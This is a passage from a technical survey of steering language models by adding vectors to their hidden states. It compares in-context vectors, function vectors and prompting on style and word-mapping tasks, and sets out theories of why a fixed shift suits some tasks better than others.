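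The vector also did more to make text informal than to make it formal, which is the usual goal of formality transfer. Formal steering did work on some casual openings. For example, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". The ratings are approximate, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.62.

Zhou and colleagues included a principal direction among their methods, which makes their results more relevant to in-context vectors. They steered for positive sentiment, sports as a topic, and either formal or informal style, depending on the model. The table gives the classifiers' confidence that the text had the target property, averaged over the three tasks.

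| Model | No steering | Principal direction | Mean difference | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% | 26.4% | 69.9% | not tested |
| SEDD | 33.4% | 41.0% | 97.1% | not tested |
| LLaDA | 35.1% | 41.7% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| DREAM | 30.8% | 45.0% | 95.5% | 54.1% |

The principal direction largely failed, as it had in Im and Li's multiple-choice test. This failure doesn't count heavily against in-context vectors, because Zhou and colleagues worked with two unmatched groups of texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, and so had no difference vectors to summarize. The direction of greatest variation among such texts could easily reflect their subject matter. The mean difference also had problems. On MDLM, it raised perplexity from 46 to 309, and on LLaDA it often had no effect on topic or style.

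Most of these scores come from classifiers or language models, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They built a vector for each of six emotions by averaging the hidden states of Reddit comments that expressed it and subtracting the average for the other categories. They added these vectors at every layer, as is done with in-context vectors. They tested them on an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people.

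At a strength of about 0.15, readers noticed the intended emotion and could still understand the text easily. The effect depended on the emotion. After excluding variation explained by other factors, strength accounted for 62% of the remaining variation in ratings for disgust, 54% for fear and only 4% for surprise. Readers' judgments of text quality had an average correlation of 0.776 with an automatic score, but the correlation ranged from 0.157 to 0.985, so an automatic judge can be a good substitute for people in some settings and nearly useless in others.

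### Comparison with a plain instruction

For most style tasks, the obvious alternative to a vector is an instruction such as "reply formally". Because an instruction takes only a handful of tokens, replacing it with a vector barely shortens the prompt compared with replacing a long list of demonstrations. The vector is therefore worth using only if it gives better results or finer control.

Chytas and Singh compared an in-context vector with demonstrations in the prompt, on a 2023 model. The comparisons with instructions all involve other vectors, and their results are mixed. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on explaining through analogies, but not on formality. Prompting scored about 4.54 out of 5 and steering 3.94. Xenos and colleagues also found that prompting beat every kind of steering on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers.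 Their own method beat the mean difference there by 0.36 to 0.47 points on a scale of 0 to 2. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the request, so a very low rating on any of them sharply lowers the score.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested the same size of Gemma 2 on writing entirely in lowercase. A mean-difference vector succeeded 95.56% of the time, compared with 80% for a direct instruction. One likely reason is that a single capital letter makes the answer fail, and the vector acts on every token, while the model may stop following an instruction partway through. Steering may help less with politeness, where an occasional lapse matters less.

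The vector's advantage also seems to shrink as models improve. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports that steering GPT-2 with a sparse-autoencoder feature brought toxicity close to zero and beat prompting. But GPT-2 is a 2019 model with no training in following instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. Braun and colleagues tested models up to Llama 3 70B and found that steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models but about the same control in large ones, because prompting gained more from scale. A plain instruction is probably harder to beat on today's much more capable models.

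In their tests, vectors gave more control than prompting but could damage the text. For the small Llama 3 1B, the average sentiment of summaries, on a scale where 0 is neutral, was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with an encouraging one. A positive vector gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Across the models, strengths above 2 seriously reduced quality. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then became repetitive. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than reading-level vectors did. Prompting had a negligible effect on quality.

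One argument for vectors is that users can adjust their strength smoothly. A prompt can ask for a "slightly" angrier reply, but it gives the writer little control over how much angrier the reply will be. Diallo and colleagues compare adjusting a vector's strength to moving a fader, and their readers' ratings suggest that the adjustment is smooth for some emotions.

Prompts and vectors also work together. In Gemma 3 12B, Braun and colleagues moved average sentiment to about 0.5 with an encouraging prompt and a vector at strength 0.5, whereas the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it damaged the summaries more than the vector alone did. The original tests of in-context vectors also combined a vector with a prompt, "Paraphrase:", but only the vector specified the style.

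## Results on word and fact mappings

When a mapping task has one correct answer, such as naming a country's capital, a researcher can score a model by comparing its output with an answer key, without a classifier or a judge. These scores are easier to interpret than those for style, where many different outputs can be acceptable. Even so, the two direct comparisons of in-context vectors with function vectors reached opposite conclusions.

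### The tasks

Brumley and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat, and Saglam and colleagues used GPT-J. The examples below are illustrations.

| Task | Example | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | increase → decrease | yes | yes |
| Synonym | big → large | yes | yes |
| Capitalization | table → Table | yes | no |
| Country to capital | France → Paris | yes | no |
| English to French | house → maison | no | yes |
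| English to Spanish | house → casa | no | yes |
| Landmark to country | Eiffel Tower → France | no | yes |
| Product to company | iPhone → Apple | no | yes |
| Person to occupation | Marie Curie → physicist | no | yes |
| Person to sport | Serena Williams → tennis | no | yes |
| Person to instrument | Miles Davis → trumpet | no | yes |

The GPT-J comparison had six more tasks. In three, the model classified news articles, judged film reviews or answered multiple-choice questions. In the other three, it picked the name of a person, place or organization out of a sentence.

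Both teams took their word lists from the collection that Todd and colleagues assembled for function vectors. They also used the same Q and A prompt without instructions.

The answer key holds one answer per input, so if it lists "decrease" as the opposite of "increase", a model that answers "reduce" is marked wrong. This probably lowers the scores for synonyms most, since many words have several good ones. However, only the start of the answer has to match. Brumley and colleagues checked the first word, so "Buenos" would pass for "Buenos Aires", and Saglam and colleagues checked only the first token.

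### Llama 2 7B Chat

With no demonstrations in the prompt, in-context vectors generally performed much better than the unaided model. Brumley and colleagues call the gains surprisingly strong. But function vectors beat in-context vectors by a wide margin on all four mapping tasks. On capitalization, for example, the in-context vector closed a little over half of the gap between the unaided model and the function vector.

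The ranking was the same when the prompt contained three demonstrations with shuffled answers. Shuffling reassigns the answers at random among the inputs, so "hot" might appear with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The demonstrations still show the layout and the kind of answer expected, but they no longer reliably show the rule.

In-context vectors performed worse here even though Brumley and colleagues tuned only that method, as they had on the style tasks. This result is therefore more reliable than the method's better performance on style, which the tuning could have helped produce.

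Function vectors did use more data. To build one, the researchers averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, then used 25 shuffled prompts to choose 20 heads. But they also tried different numbers of pairs for the in-context vectors, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation.

### Transfer to natural sentences

Few people write prompts with the letters Q and A, so Brumley and colleagues also placed each input in an ordinary sentence for the model to complete. They used the same vectors as before. In some sentences, an article such as "the" naturally comes before the answer, so they counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

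Both kinds of vector generally lost accuracy. Function vectors still did considerably better than the unaided model on every task. In-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks, but on others they did very little better than the unaided model or no better at all.

Brumley and colleagues again blame overfitting to the style of the pairs, but that can't fully explain the result, because the prompts used to build the function vectors had the same Q and A layout. How the two methods extract or apply a vector must also matter. A developer using an in-context vector for a mapping task should at least test it on the wording that users will type.

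### GPT-J

On GPT-J the order reversed. Saglam and colleagues tested 256 queries per task and counted all of them, including those the model could not answer even with demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% margins of error. The last column gives the model's accuracy without a vector when the prompt contained five demonstrations with shuffled answers.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Five shuffled demonstrations |
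|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 23.4 ± 5.2 | 40.2 ± 5.3 | 52.0 ± 6.2 |
| Product to company | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 29.3 ± 5.6 | 43.0 ± 5.3 | 57.4 ± 6.1 |
| Person to occupation | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.3 ± 2.5 | 17.2 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 5.7 |
| Landmark to country | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 60.9 ± 6.0 | 62.7 ± 5.1 | 66.8 ± 5.8 |
| Antonym | 2.3 ± 1.9 | 35.2 ± 5.9 | 46.4 ± 5.6 | 37.5 ± 6.0 |
| Synonym | 1.2 ± 1.3 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 3.6 | 6.2 ± 3.0 |
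| Person to sport | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 12.9 ± 3.5 | 85.5 ± 4.3 |
| Location in a sentence | 6.6 ± 3.1 | 37.9 ± 6.0 | 26.4 ± 5.1 | 23.4 ± 5.2 |

Without demonstrations, the in-context vector scored higher than the function vector on 14 of the 15 tasks, though some of these leads are too small to mean much. If two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. This gives a clear lead of 16.8 ± 7.4 points on English to French, but 1.8 ± 7.9 on landmark to country, which is effectively a tie. By this measure, the in-context vector was clearly better on eight tasks, the function vector was clearly better on one (finding a location in a sentence), and the other six showed no clear difference.

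The model knows French, but it scores zero in the first column because the bare prompt doesn't indicate what kind of answer to give. Part of any vector's effect here is to supply that information.

Results from Kwon and colleagues suggest how large that part can be. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose only among the permitted labels, it classified 75.0% of news articles and 86.8% of film reviews correctly without a vector. Function vectors raised these scores by only about 1.2 and 0.5 percentage points. GPT-J, which had to produce the label from its whole vocabulary, scored 0.0% on both kinds of task, and a function vector raised its news score to 30.1%. The models and prompts differ, but much of the gain on a bare prompt seems likely to come from getting the model to answer in the right form.

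### Sports and shuffled answers

The person-to-sport results show how much can still be missing. The in-context vector reached 12.9%, while five demonstrations gave 85.5%.

Saglam and colleagues label this setting simply as few-shot, but the setup they describe shuffles the answers in the demonstrations, as Todd and colleagues had done. The other scores Saglam and colleagues report are consistent with shuffling. After five examples, for instance, GPT-J picked out the name of a person in a sentence only 11.7% of the time, which would be surprisingly poor if the examples had been correct.

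Randomly shuffling five answers leaves one in its original place on average. In this task, more than one may end up correct, because several of the athletes in a prompt may play the same sport. The shuffled examples therefore still carry some information about the rule, and they make it clear that the answer should be a sport. That was enough for GPT-J to name the right sport for most of the athletes, so the model must already contain these facts. The in-context vector rarely elicited them.

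Other vectors did little better. Saglam and colleagues also trained their own vector, a weighted sum of attention heads' outputs at each layer, using gradient descent to adjust the weights. This vector had the highest score in 29 of their 30 tests, but reached only 16.0 ± 4.5% on person to sport without demonstrations.

The researchers also added each vector to the shuffled prompts. These are the average accuracies over all 15 tasks:

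| Prompt | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.2% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| Five shuffled demonstrations | 42.5% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

On GPT-J, most of the in-context vector's advantage over the function vector appeared when the prompt contained no hint of what to answer. With shuffled demonstrations, its lead shrank from about seven points to two. The function vector was ahead on six tasks, and the only clear difference was on finding a person's name, where the in-context vector led by 9.7 ± 8.0 points. On person to sport, adding the in-context vector changed the score from 85.5% to 83.3%, which is within the margin of error.

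### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two comparisons shared only two tasks, antonyms and synonyms, so their results directly conflict only on those. On both tasks, function vectors did better on Llama 2 7B Chat and in-context vectors did better on GPT-J. Both comparisons took their data and bare prompt from the same source, so these are unlikely to explain the conflict.

Tuning the strength does not explain the difference in results, because better tuning should have helped in-context vectors. They lost when Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength on each task, but won when Saglam and colleagues used a default strength of 0.1 for language tasks.

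Scoring doesn't explain it well either. Checking only the first token is more lenient than checking the first word, but it is equally lenient for both vectors. It could reverse their ranking only if in-context vectors often produced answers that began correctly and then went wrong. That can't happen with antonyms and synonyms, because Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which each word is a single token.

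The format of the pairs is a more serious possibility. Brumley and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs for their mapping tasks after rewrite pairs had failed on capitalization. Saglam and colleagues describe the in-context vector as the first principal component of the differences between hidden states, but when describing their experiments, they do not specify which texts they contrasted. If they used rewrite pairs, such as "increase" and "decrease", then the failure on capitalization does not carry over to their tasks. That would not be too surprising, because the landmark is still in the prompt, so a vector that pushes the model toward country names in general might be enough to map landmarks to countries.

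The code also differs, since Saglam and colleagues ran function vectors with the original code but wrote their own version of in-context vectors. A reimplementation may omit details that matter, such as rescaling the hidden state, or may work better than the original. Their function vectors also scored lower than the 57.5% that Todd and colleagues reported for GPT-J, partly because that figure covers only queries the model could answer with demonstrations.

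The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the models. Llama 2 7B Chat was trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, while GPT-J was trained for neither. A chat model may respond to a bare word after the letter Q by discussing it, while GPT-J may simply continue the text, so the vector would have to change a different default behavior in each model. Saglam and colleagues credit the in-context vector's success to having a separate vector for each layer, as their trained vector does. But Brumley and colleagues also added the vector at every layer, so this cannot explain why the two results differ.

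The model and the implementation seem the most plausible explanations, but the published results cannot separate their effects. Running both teams' code on both models would largely settle the question. Until someone does this, the evidence does not show that either kind of vector is generally better at mapping tasks.

### Mean-difference vectors on newer models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the choice of model matters. Nadaf tested vectors on 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf calls these function vectors, but they are mean differences. Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden states over prompts with correct demonstrations, subtracted the average over prompts without any, and added the result to the last token at one layer.

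The same method could succeed at a task on one model and fail on another. Accuracy at naming a word's category, or hypernym (such as "animal" for "dog"), was 8.5% on base Llama and 90.2% on base Gemma. Capitalization accuracy was between 41.3% and 86.5% on the Llama and Gemma models but below 9% on Mistral. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. Given differences this large, a reversal between Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-J seems less surprising.

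Nadaf also wrote eight prompts for each task, including "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", where {X} stands for the input word, so a vector built from one wording could be tested on another. The table gives average accuracy on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Country to capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |
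| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capitalization | 41.3% | 34.8% |

Most of these vectors transferred well. Those that failed on a new wording had usually been weak on their original wording too. There was no measurable difference between prompt pairs with similar styles, such as two questions, and pairs with different styles, such as a question and a line of code.

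These results are more encouraging than those Brumley and colleagues found for in-context vectors in natural sentences, but the test was easier. Every prompt named or described the task, so the vector never had to convey it alone. Models that did better without a vector also did better with one, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across tasks. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vectors redirect abilities the models already have. The scores are also the best over many layers and at least eight steering strengths, on lists of only 60 to 95 word pairs, so some are probably too high. Even so, the vectors raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points over the same prompts without steering, which is too much to explain by the choice of the best settings alone.

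Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared an additive vector with a conceptor, a matrix that rescales the hidden state by a different amount in each direction. A conceptor's effect therefore depends on the hidden state, while a fixed vector adds the same shift every time. They tested both on six mapping tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English to French, in two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. The conceptor matched or beat the vector in 14 of 18 comparisons.

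That result is weaker evidence about additive vectors than it seems. Razdan and Balamurugan tried 24 settings of the conceptor at each layer but only one strength for the vector, 2.3. Their vector was also a plain average of hidden states with nothing subtracted, the kind that had done poorly for Todd and colleagues. The scoring was very lenient, since the next token only had to begin with the first three letters of the right answer. "Decline" would therefore count as correct when the answer was "decrease". The scoring also ignored case, so the capitalization task did not test capitalization. Razdan and Balamurugan acknowledge the unequal searches and the scoring, and present the comparison as background to their main experiment.

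Together, the two papers suggest that adding a fixed vector can work well on many word and fact mappings, at least when the prompt names the task. Neither paper tested in-context vectors, so they don't show that adding a principal direction at every layer would work as well.

### Numerical functions

The tasks so far draw on things a language model learned in training. Saglam and colleagues also tested vectors on functions that the model could know only from the prompt. They used small versions of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, which other researchers had trained solely to predict the values of functions. Each prompt lists inputs with their outputs and ends with a new input. In the simplest case, an input x is a list of 20 numbers, and the function is

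f(x) = w · x

The 20 coefficients in w are random and differ from prompt to prompt, so a vector for this task has to carry the coefficients themselves, not just the fact that the function is linear. The other functions were small neural networks and linear functions with only three nonzero coefficients.

Shuffling the outputs would not disrupt in-context learning here, because the model would still fit a linear function to the shuffled numbers. The researchers instead used prompts longer than those in training, which had about 40 examples for linear functions and about 100 for the networks. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the prompt, so the later positions were untrained and the predictions got worse. A vector that held the function should have brought the error back down.

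At the default strength of 0.1, the in-context vector made predictions slightly worse than the unaided model's. The researchers then tuned the strength, but even the best setting, 1.5, increased the error overall. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions, and the trained vector brought performance close to what the model achieved at the prompt lengths it was trained on.

In this test, Saglam and colleagues made more adjustments for function vectors than for in-context vectors. They added the function vectors at three layers, increased the number of attention heads from 10 to 35 and inserted dummy examples into the prompts. For in-context vectors they tuned only the strength, arguing that the method already adds a separate vector at each layer and acts on every token. The test also mixes two problems, since a vector could contain the right coefficients and still fail to compensate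 for untrained positions.

A second experiment, which avoids the untrained positions, gave a similar result. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer model on linear functions of six numbers. Random guessing gave an average squared error of about 1.2. Copying a hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations into one without, as Hendel and colleagues had done, reduced the error to about 0.25. A principal direction computed from the joined hidden states of all layers, which is similar to an in-context vector, did hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues had chosen the prompt format in which copied hidden states worked best, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

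Tiny models that have seen nothing but numbers may say little about language models, but numerical functions are hard for vectors in a full-sized model too. Kwon and colleagues measured average squared error on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Linear functions | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Vector computed for each query | 5.13 | 3.45 |
| Function vector | 5.23 | 3.63 |
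| Task vector | 5.97 | 4.05 |

They did not include in-context vectors. On linear functions, every vector, including the one that Kwon and colleagues computed separately for each query, performed much worse than the demonstrations. Other vectors therefore also perform poorly when the model has to learn the mapping from the examples, although the two experiments on small models suggest that in-context vectors do worse than most.

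## Why one vector suits some tasks better than others

In-context vectors can make text less toxic or more positive, but they are less reliable with capitals and antonyms. This may be partly because a fixed vector can only make one fixed change, though that argument is incomplete.

### The fixed-shift argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Making a text formal requires roughly the same shift in the hidden state, whatever the text is about.
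2. Naming capitals requires a different output for each country.
3. An in-context vector adds the same numbers to the hidden state for every input.

It concludes that the vector should work for formality and fail for capitals.

Premise 3 is true, although the rescaling step makes the resulting turn depend on the hidden state. Premise 1 is plausible but not guaranteed, since replacing "gotta" and removing exclamation marks might need quite different shifts. The argument has a gap between premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is about outputs and premise 3 is about hidden states, so the conclusion follows only if different outputs need different shifts. They don't, since function vectors are also fixed and work well for naming different countries' capitals.

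One way a fixed shift can produce different outputs is by favoring a whole class of answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives three possible next words these scores, and that a vector adds 3 to the score of every capital:

| Next word | After "France" | With the vector | After "Poland" | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
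| Warsaw | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The vector makes the same change in both cases, but the top word is now Paris for France and Warsaw for Poland because the prompts name different countries.

A fixed shift can also switch on a lookup in the later layers. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, which stand for France, Poland and "a capital is wanted", and a later feed-forward network computes

Paris signal = max(0, France + capital − 1)

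Warsaw signal = max(0, Poland + capital − 1)

For France, the hidden state is (1, 0, 0) and both signals are 0. Adding the vector (0, 0, 1) raises the Paris signal to 1 and leaves the Warsaw signal at 0. For Poland, the same vector raises only the Warsaw signal. The vector contains neither answer, because the facts are in the network's weights.

This lookup depends on the max, which makes the layer nonlinear. If all the later layers were linear, they would turn h + v into Wh + Wv for some matrix W, so the vector would change the scores by the same amount, Wv, for every input. That could still raise the scores of capitals as a class, but it could not switch on a lookup.

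Function vectors seem to work partly by making particular output words more likely and partly in some other way. Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's function vector for capitals directly into next-token probabilities, and the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The antonym vector gave words such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but would rarely be the right answer. They then built substitute vectors that matched the originals' probabilities for the top 100 tokens. The substitute scored 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2%.

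Favoring the right class of words may explain much of the success on capitals, but antonyms seem to need something more. The evidence on capitals is noisy, though: the substitute's score varied by 18.5 points between runs, and matching the whole vocabulary lowered it to 29.0%. A vector that only favored a class of words should also work about as well in the late layers as in the middle ones, but function vectors lose most of their effect in the late layers.

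### When one shift fits every fact

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how a model can recall facts by adding a vector to the query's hidden state. The theory builds on the well-known property of word embeddings that Paris − France + Poland is close to Warsaw.

In their model, a word and its answer share a part that identifies the item, and they differ mainly in how strongly they express the task. With two numbers, the first for "capital city" and the second for the country, the words might look like this:

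- France: (0.1, 1)
- Paris: (1, 1)
- Poland: (0.1, −1)
- Warsaw: (1, −1)

Adding (1, 0) to France gives (1.1, 1), which points in almost the same direction as Paris. Adding it to Poland gives (1.1, −1), which points toward Warsaw. Without the vector, the closest match to each country is the country itself. So in this model a single shift works for both capitals, as premise 1 assumes it does for formality.

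Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer can learn to produce such a vector from demonstrations. When it is trained on question-and-answer sentences, the vector contains almost nothing but the task, and adding it to any other query for the same task gives the right answer. Training on lists of word pairs instead leaves parts in the vector that are specific to particular items, so the error never disappears. In their simulation, it stayed at about 20%.

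They also found the pattern in a real model, GPT-2 medium. At layer 22, adding the task's vector to a country's representation gave roughly the capital's representation. The same was true for matching national animals to their countries.

The theory covers only two items per task and single-token answers, and Bu and colleagues don't claim that it explains harder tasks. It also concerns a vector that the model's own attention builds from demonstrations, which is closer to a function vector than to an in-context vector.

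In the example, the rewrite pairs give Paris − France and Warsaw − Poland the same difference, (0.9, 0), so an in-context vector built from them would point in the right direction. The vector would only have to encode the difference between city names and country names, because the query supplies the country. Real hidden states are evidently not always this regular, since rewrite pairs failed even on capitalization.

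### Mappings that run both ways

A single shift cannot perform some mappings. If adding v turns "hot" into "cold" and also turns "cold" into "hot", then adding it twice changes nothing, so v must be zero. Todd and colleagues therefore give antonyms as an example of a task that no fixed offset between word embeddings can perform.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a related limit for task vectors from its conjecture that an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration. The proof uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, which estimates the mapping from inputs to outputs as a matrix W. Each demonstration contributes the outer product of its output and its input. With one demonstration, W is a single outer product abᵀ, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, and

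Wx = (b · x)a

So whatever the input, the output is a multiple of a.

Now suppose W has to turn x into y and y back into x. Both are then multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y gives

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

So c is 1 or −1. The matrix can copy x or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap x with anything else.

To test this on Llama 7B, the researchers combined ordinary mappings with their reverses. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". They used ten demonstrations and copied the task vector from the final arrow. The table gives accuracy for some of the mappings.

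| Mapping | Demonstrations, one way | Task vector, one way | Demonstrations, both ways | Task vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| "Go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The letter task is the clearest case, because the model performs it perfectly in both directions with the demonstrations in the prompt. With the task vector, the model usually gave the right letter but often in the wrong case, so about half its answers were correct. The other results are harder to interpret. Translating both ways is difficult even with the demonstrations in the prompt, so only part of the drop comes from using a vector.

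The two exceptions were copying letters, where the task vector scored 98% and demonstrations scored 100%, and antonyms, where the scores were 73% and 83%. The paper matches these to the two cases that the proof allows, treating antonyms as the case with the reversed sign. Another possible explanation for antonyms is that "give the opposite" is a single familiar rule that works in both directions, so the vector only has to trigger it.

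Taken literally, the theory also predicts more failures than occur. If every output were a multiple of a, a task vector couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals either, yet it did so with 91% accuracy. The nonlinear layers of a real model must add something the linear version lacks.

A task vector is also not exactly equivalent to a single demonstration. In Llama 13B, a task vector with no demonstrations in the prompt scored 85.2% on grammatical tasks such as plurals, compared with 56.2% for one ordinary demonstration. On factual knowledge the two were about equal, at 68.8% and 69.5%. A vector that combines ten demonstrations may convey the task better than any one of them.

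The proposed remedy is to keep some demonstrations in the prompt and insert a separate vector at each arrow. With four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on two-way mappings from 70.4% with a single vector to 72.5%, a small gain given that it requires putting demonstrations back in the prompt.

These experiments all used task vectors, but an in-context vector built from rewrite pairs has a similar limit, which follows from arithmetic. When the task is to switch a letter's case, the difference vector for "a" and "A" is the opposite of the one for "A" and "a". If the pairs run equally in both directions, the mean difference is zero and the principal direction has no preferred sign. Whichever sign the researcher chooses, the vector pushes every letter toward the same case, which is right for only half of them. Question-and-answer pairs don't cancel, because both texts contain the same input,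 so a vector built from them could in principle encode the rule "switch the case".

### What the attention heads show

Brumley and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention heads. They used the measure with which Todd and colleagues choose heads for function vectors, called the causal indirect effect. It compares two runs on the same shuffled prompt, one of them with a single head's output replaced by its average over intact prompts:

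causal effect = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

For example, if the replacement raises the model's probability of "cold" after a shuffled prompt from 0.10 to 0.18, that head's effect is 0.08. In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations.

For each task, Brumley and colleagues added up the effects of the 20 most influential attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat. The totals correlated strongly with how well function vectors performed. Function vectors worked well for naming capitals, which had a high total, and poorly for detoxification, which had a low one. The researchers conclude that a few heads carry most of the information for precise tasks, whereas broader behaviors don't depend on attention alone.

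The correlation is less informative than it looks. It covers only six tasks, four mapping and two behavioral, so it may largely reflect the difference between those two kinds. It is also partly expected from the definition of a function vector, which is the sum of these heads' average outputs and so should work well when inserting those outputs separately works well.

The measure may also be unsuited to behavioral tasks. Shuffling the answers in an antonym prompt hides the rule, but shuffling the clean sentences in a detoxification prompt still leaves a clean sentence after every toxic one. The prompt still shows which style to use, so restoring a head can recover less. A toxic sentence also has many acceptable rewrites, and the measure counts only the probability of one reference answer. A low total could therefore mean either that no small set of heads matters or that the measure can't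 detect one.

The correlation is even weaker evidence about in-context vectors, because their construction doesn't select heads. A low total is a reason to expect a function vector to fail, but not to expect an in-context vector to succeed.

In-context vectors struggle with precise tasks, but function vectors work well on them, even though both are single directions in the same space. So a suitable direction exists. Brumley and colleagues suggest that in-context vectors struggle because a single direction in such a broad space is unlikely to contain the fine mechanism the task needs, but a direction doesn't have to contain the mechanism if it can trigger it. More likely, contrasting pairs of texts doesn't reliably find that direction, or adding a vector at every layer disrupts the computation it should trigger.

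### Predicting failure from the pairs

If a behavior needs the same shift for every input, the difference vectors should point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests whether this similarity predicts successful steering. It covers 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and, for each one, builds a mean-difference vector at layer 13 from 250 multiple-choice pairs. Steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

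Behaviors whose difference vectors had a higher average cosine similarity with the steering vector showed larger effects and fewer reversals. A second predictor, the discriminability index d′, measures how well the hidden states of the two kinds of text separate when projected onto the steering vector:

d′ = gap between the two averages / typical spread within each group

d′ is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread, which is the square root of the average of the two variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so shifting every text by the same amount would leave many on the wrong side.

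The same behaviors tended to be easy or hard to steer across seven formats for the pairs, some with added instructions or demonstrations, even though the resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. This suggests that some behaviors do not correspond to one consistent direction, whatever the pairs.

In later work, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of separation still predicted success after they controlled for differences between layers and datasets. In artificial data where they knew each feature's true direction, better separation also meant a more accurate estimate of that direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a sparse-autoencoder feature's similarity to its neighbors helps predict how steerable it is.

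In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose the layer for a mean-difference vector. They tested five behaviors on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Searching all 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs, while searching only the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that the shorter search achieved.

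| Task and source of the hidden states | Best layer by d′ | Best three layers by d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The method in the last row is the closest to an in-context vector, which also uses the final token of each text. Its predictions were the least reliable, and its vectors were usually weaker too. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the best last-token vector scored 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best averaged vector scored 0.98.

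Predicting whether steering would work on a single answer was much harder. Hundia and colleagues ran each steered answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its hidden state fell on. In multiple choice, this check matched the actual result almost perfectly for behaviors with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10, but was close to chance for behaviors with a d′ between 1.7 and 2.5. In free text, it was inconsistent for every kind of vector. The geometry can therefore help a researcher decide whether and where to steer, but the researcher still has to read the output to see whether steering worked.

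### A check on agreement

Before generating any text, a researcher can measure how well the difference vectors agree by computing each one's cosine similarity with their mean. This overstates agreement in small sets, because the mean includes the vector being compared. Even if m difference vectors are unrelated and have equal lengths, each has a similarity of about 1/√m with the mean, or 0.45 for five pairs.

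Comparing the pairs with one another avoids this problem:

1. At each layer, divide every difference vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
2. Average the results to get a vector a.
3. Compute the average similarity between different pairs:

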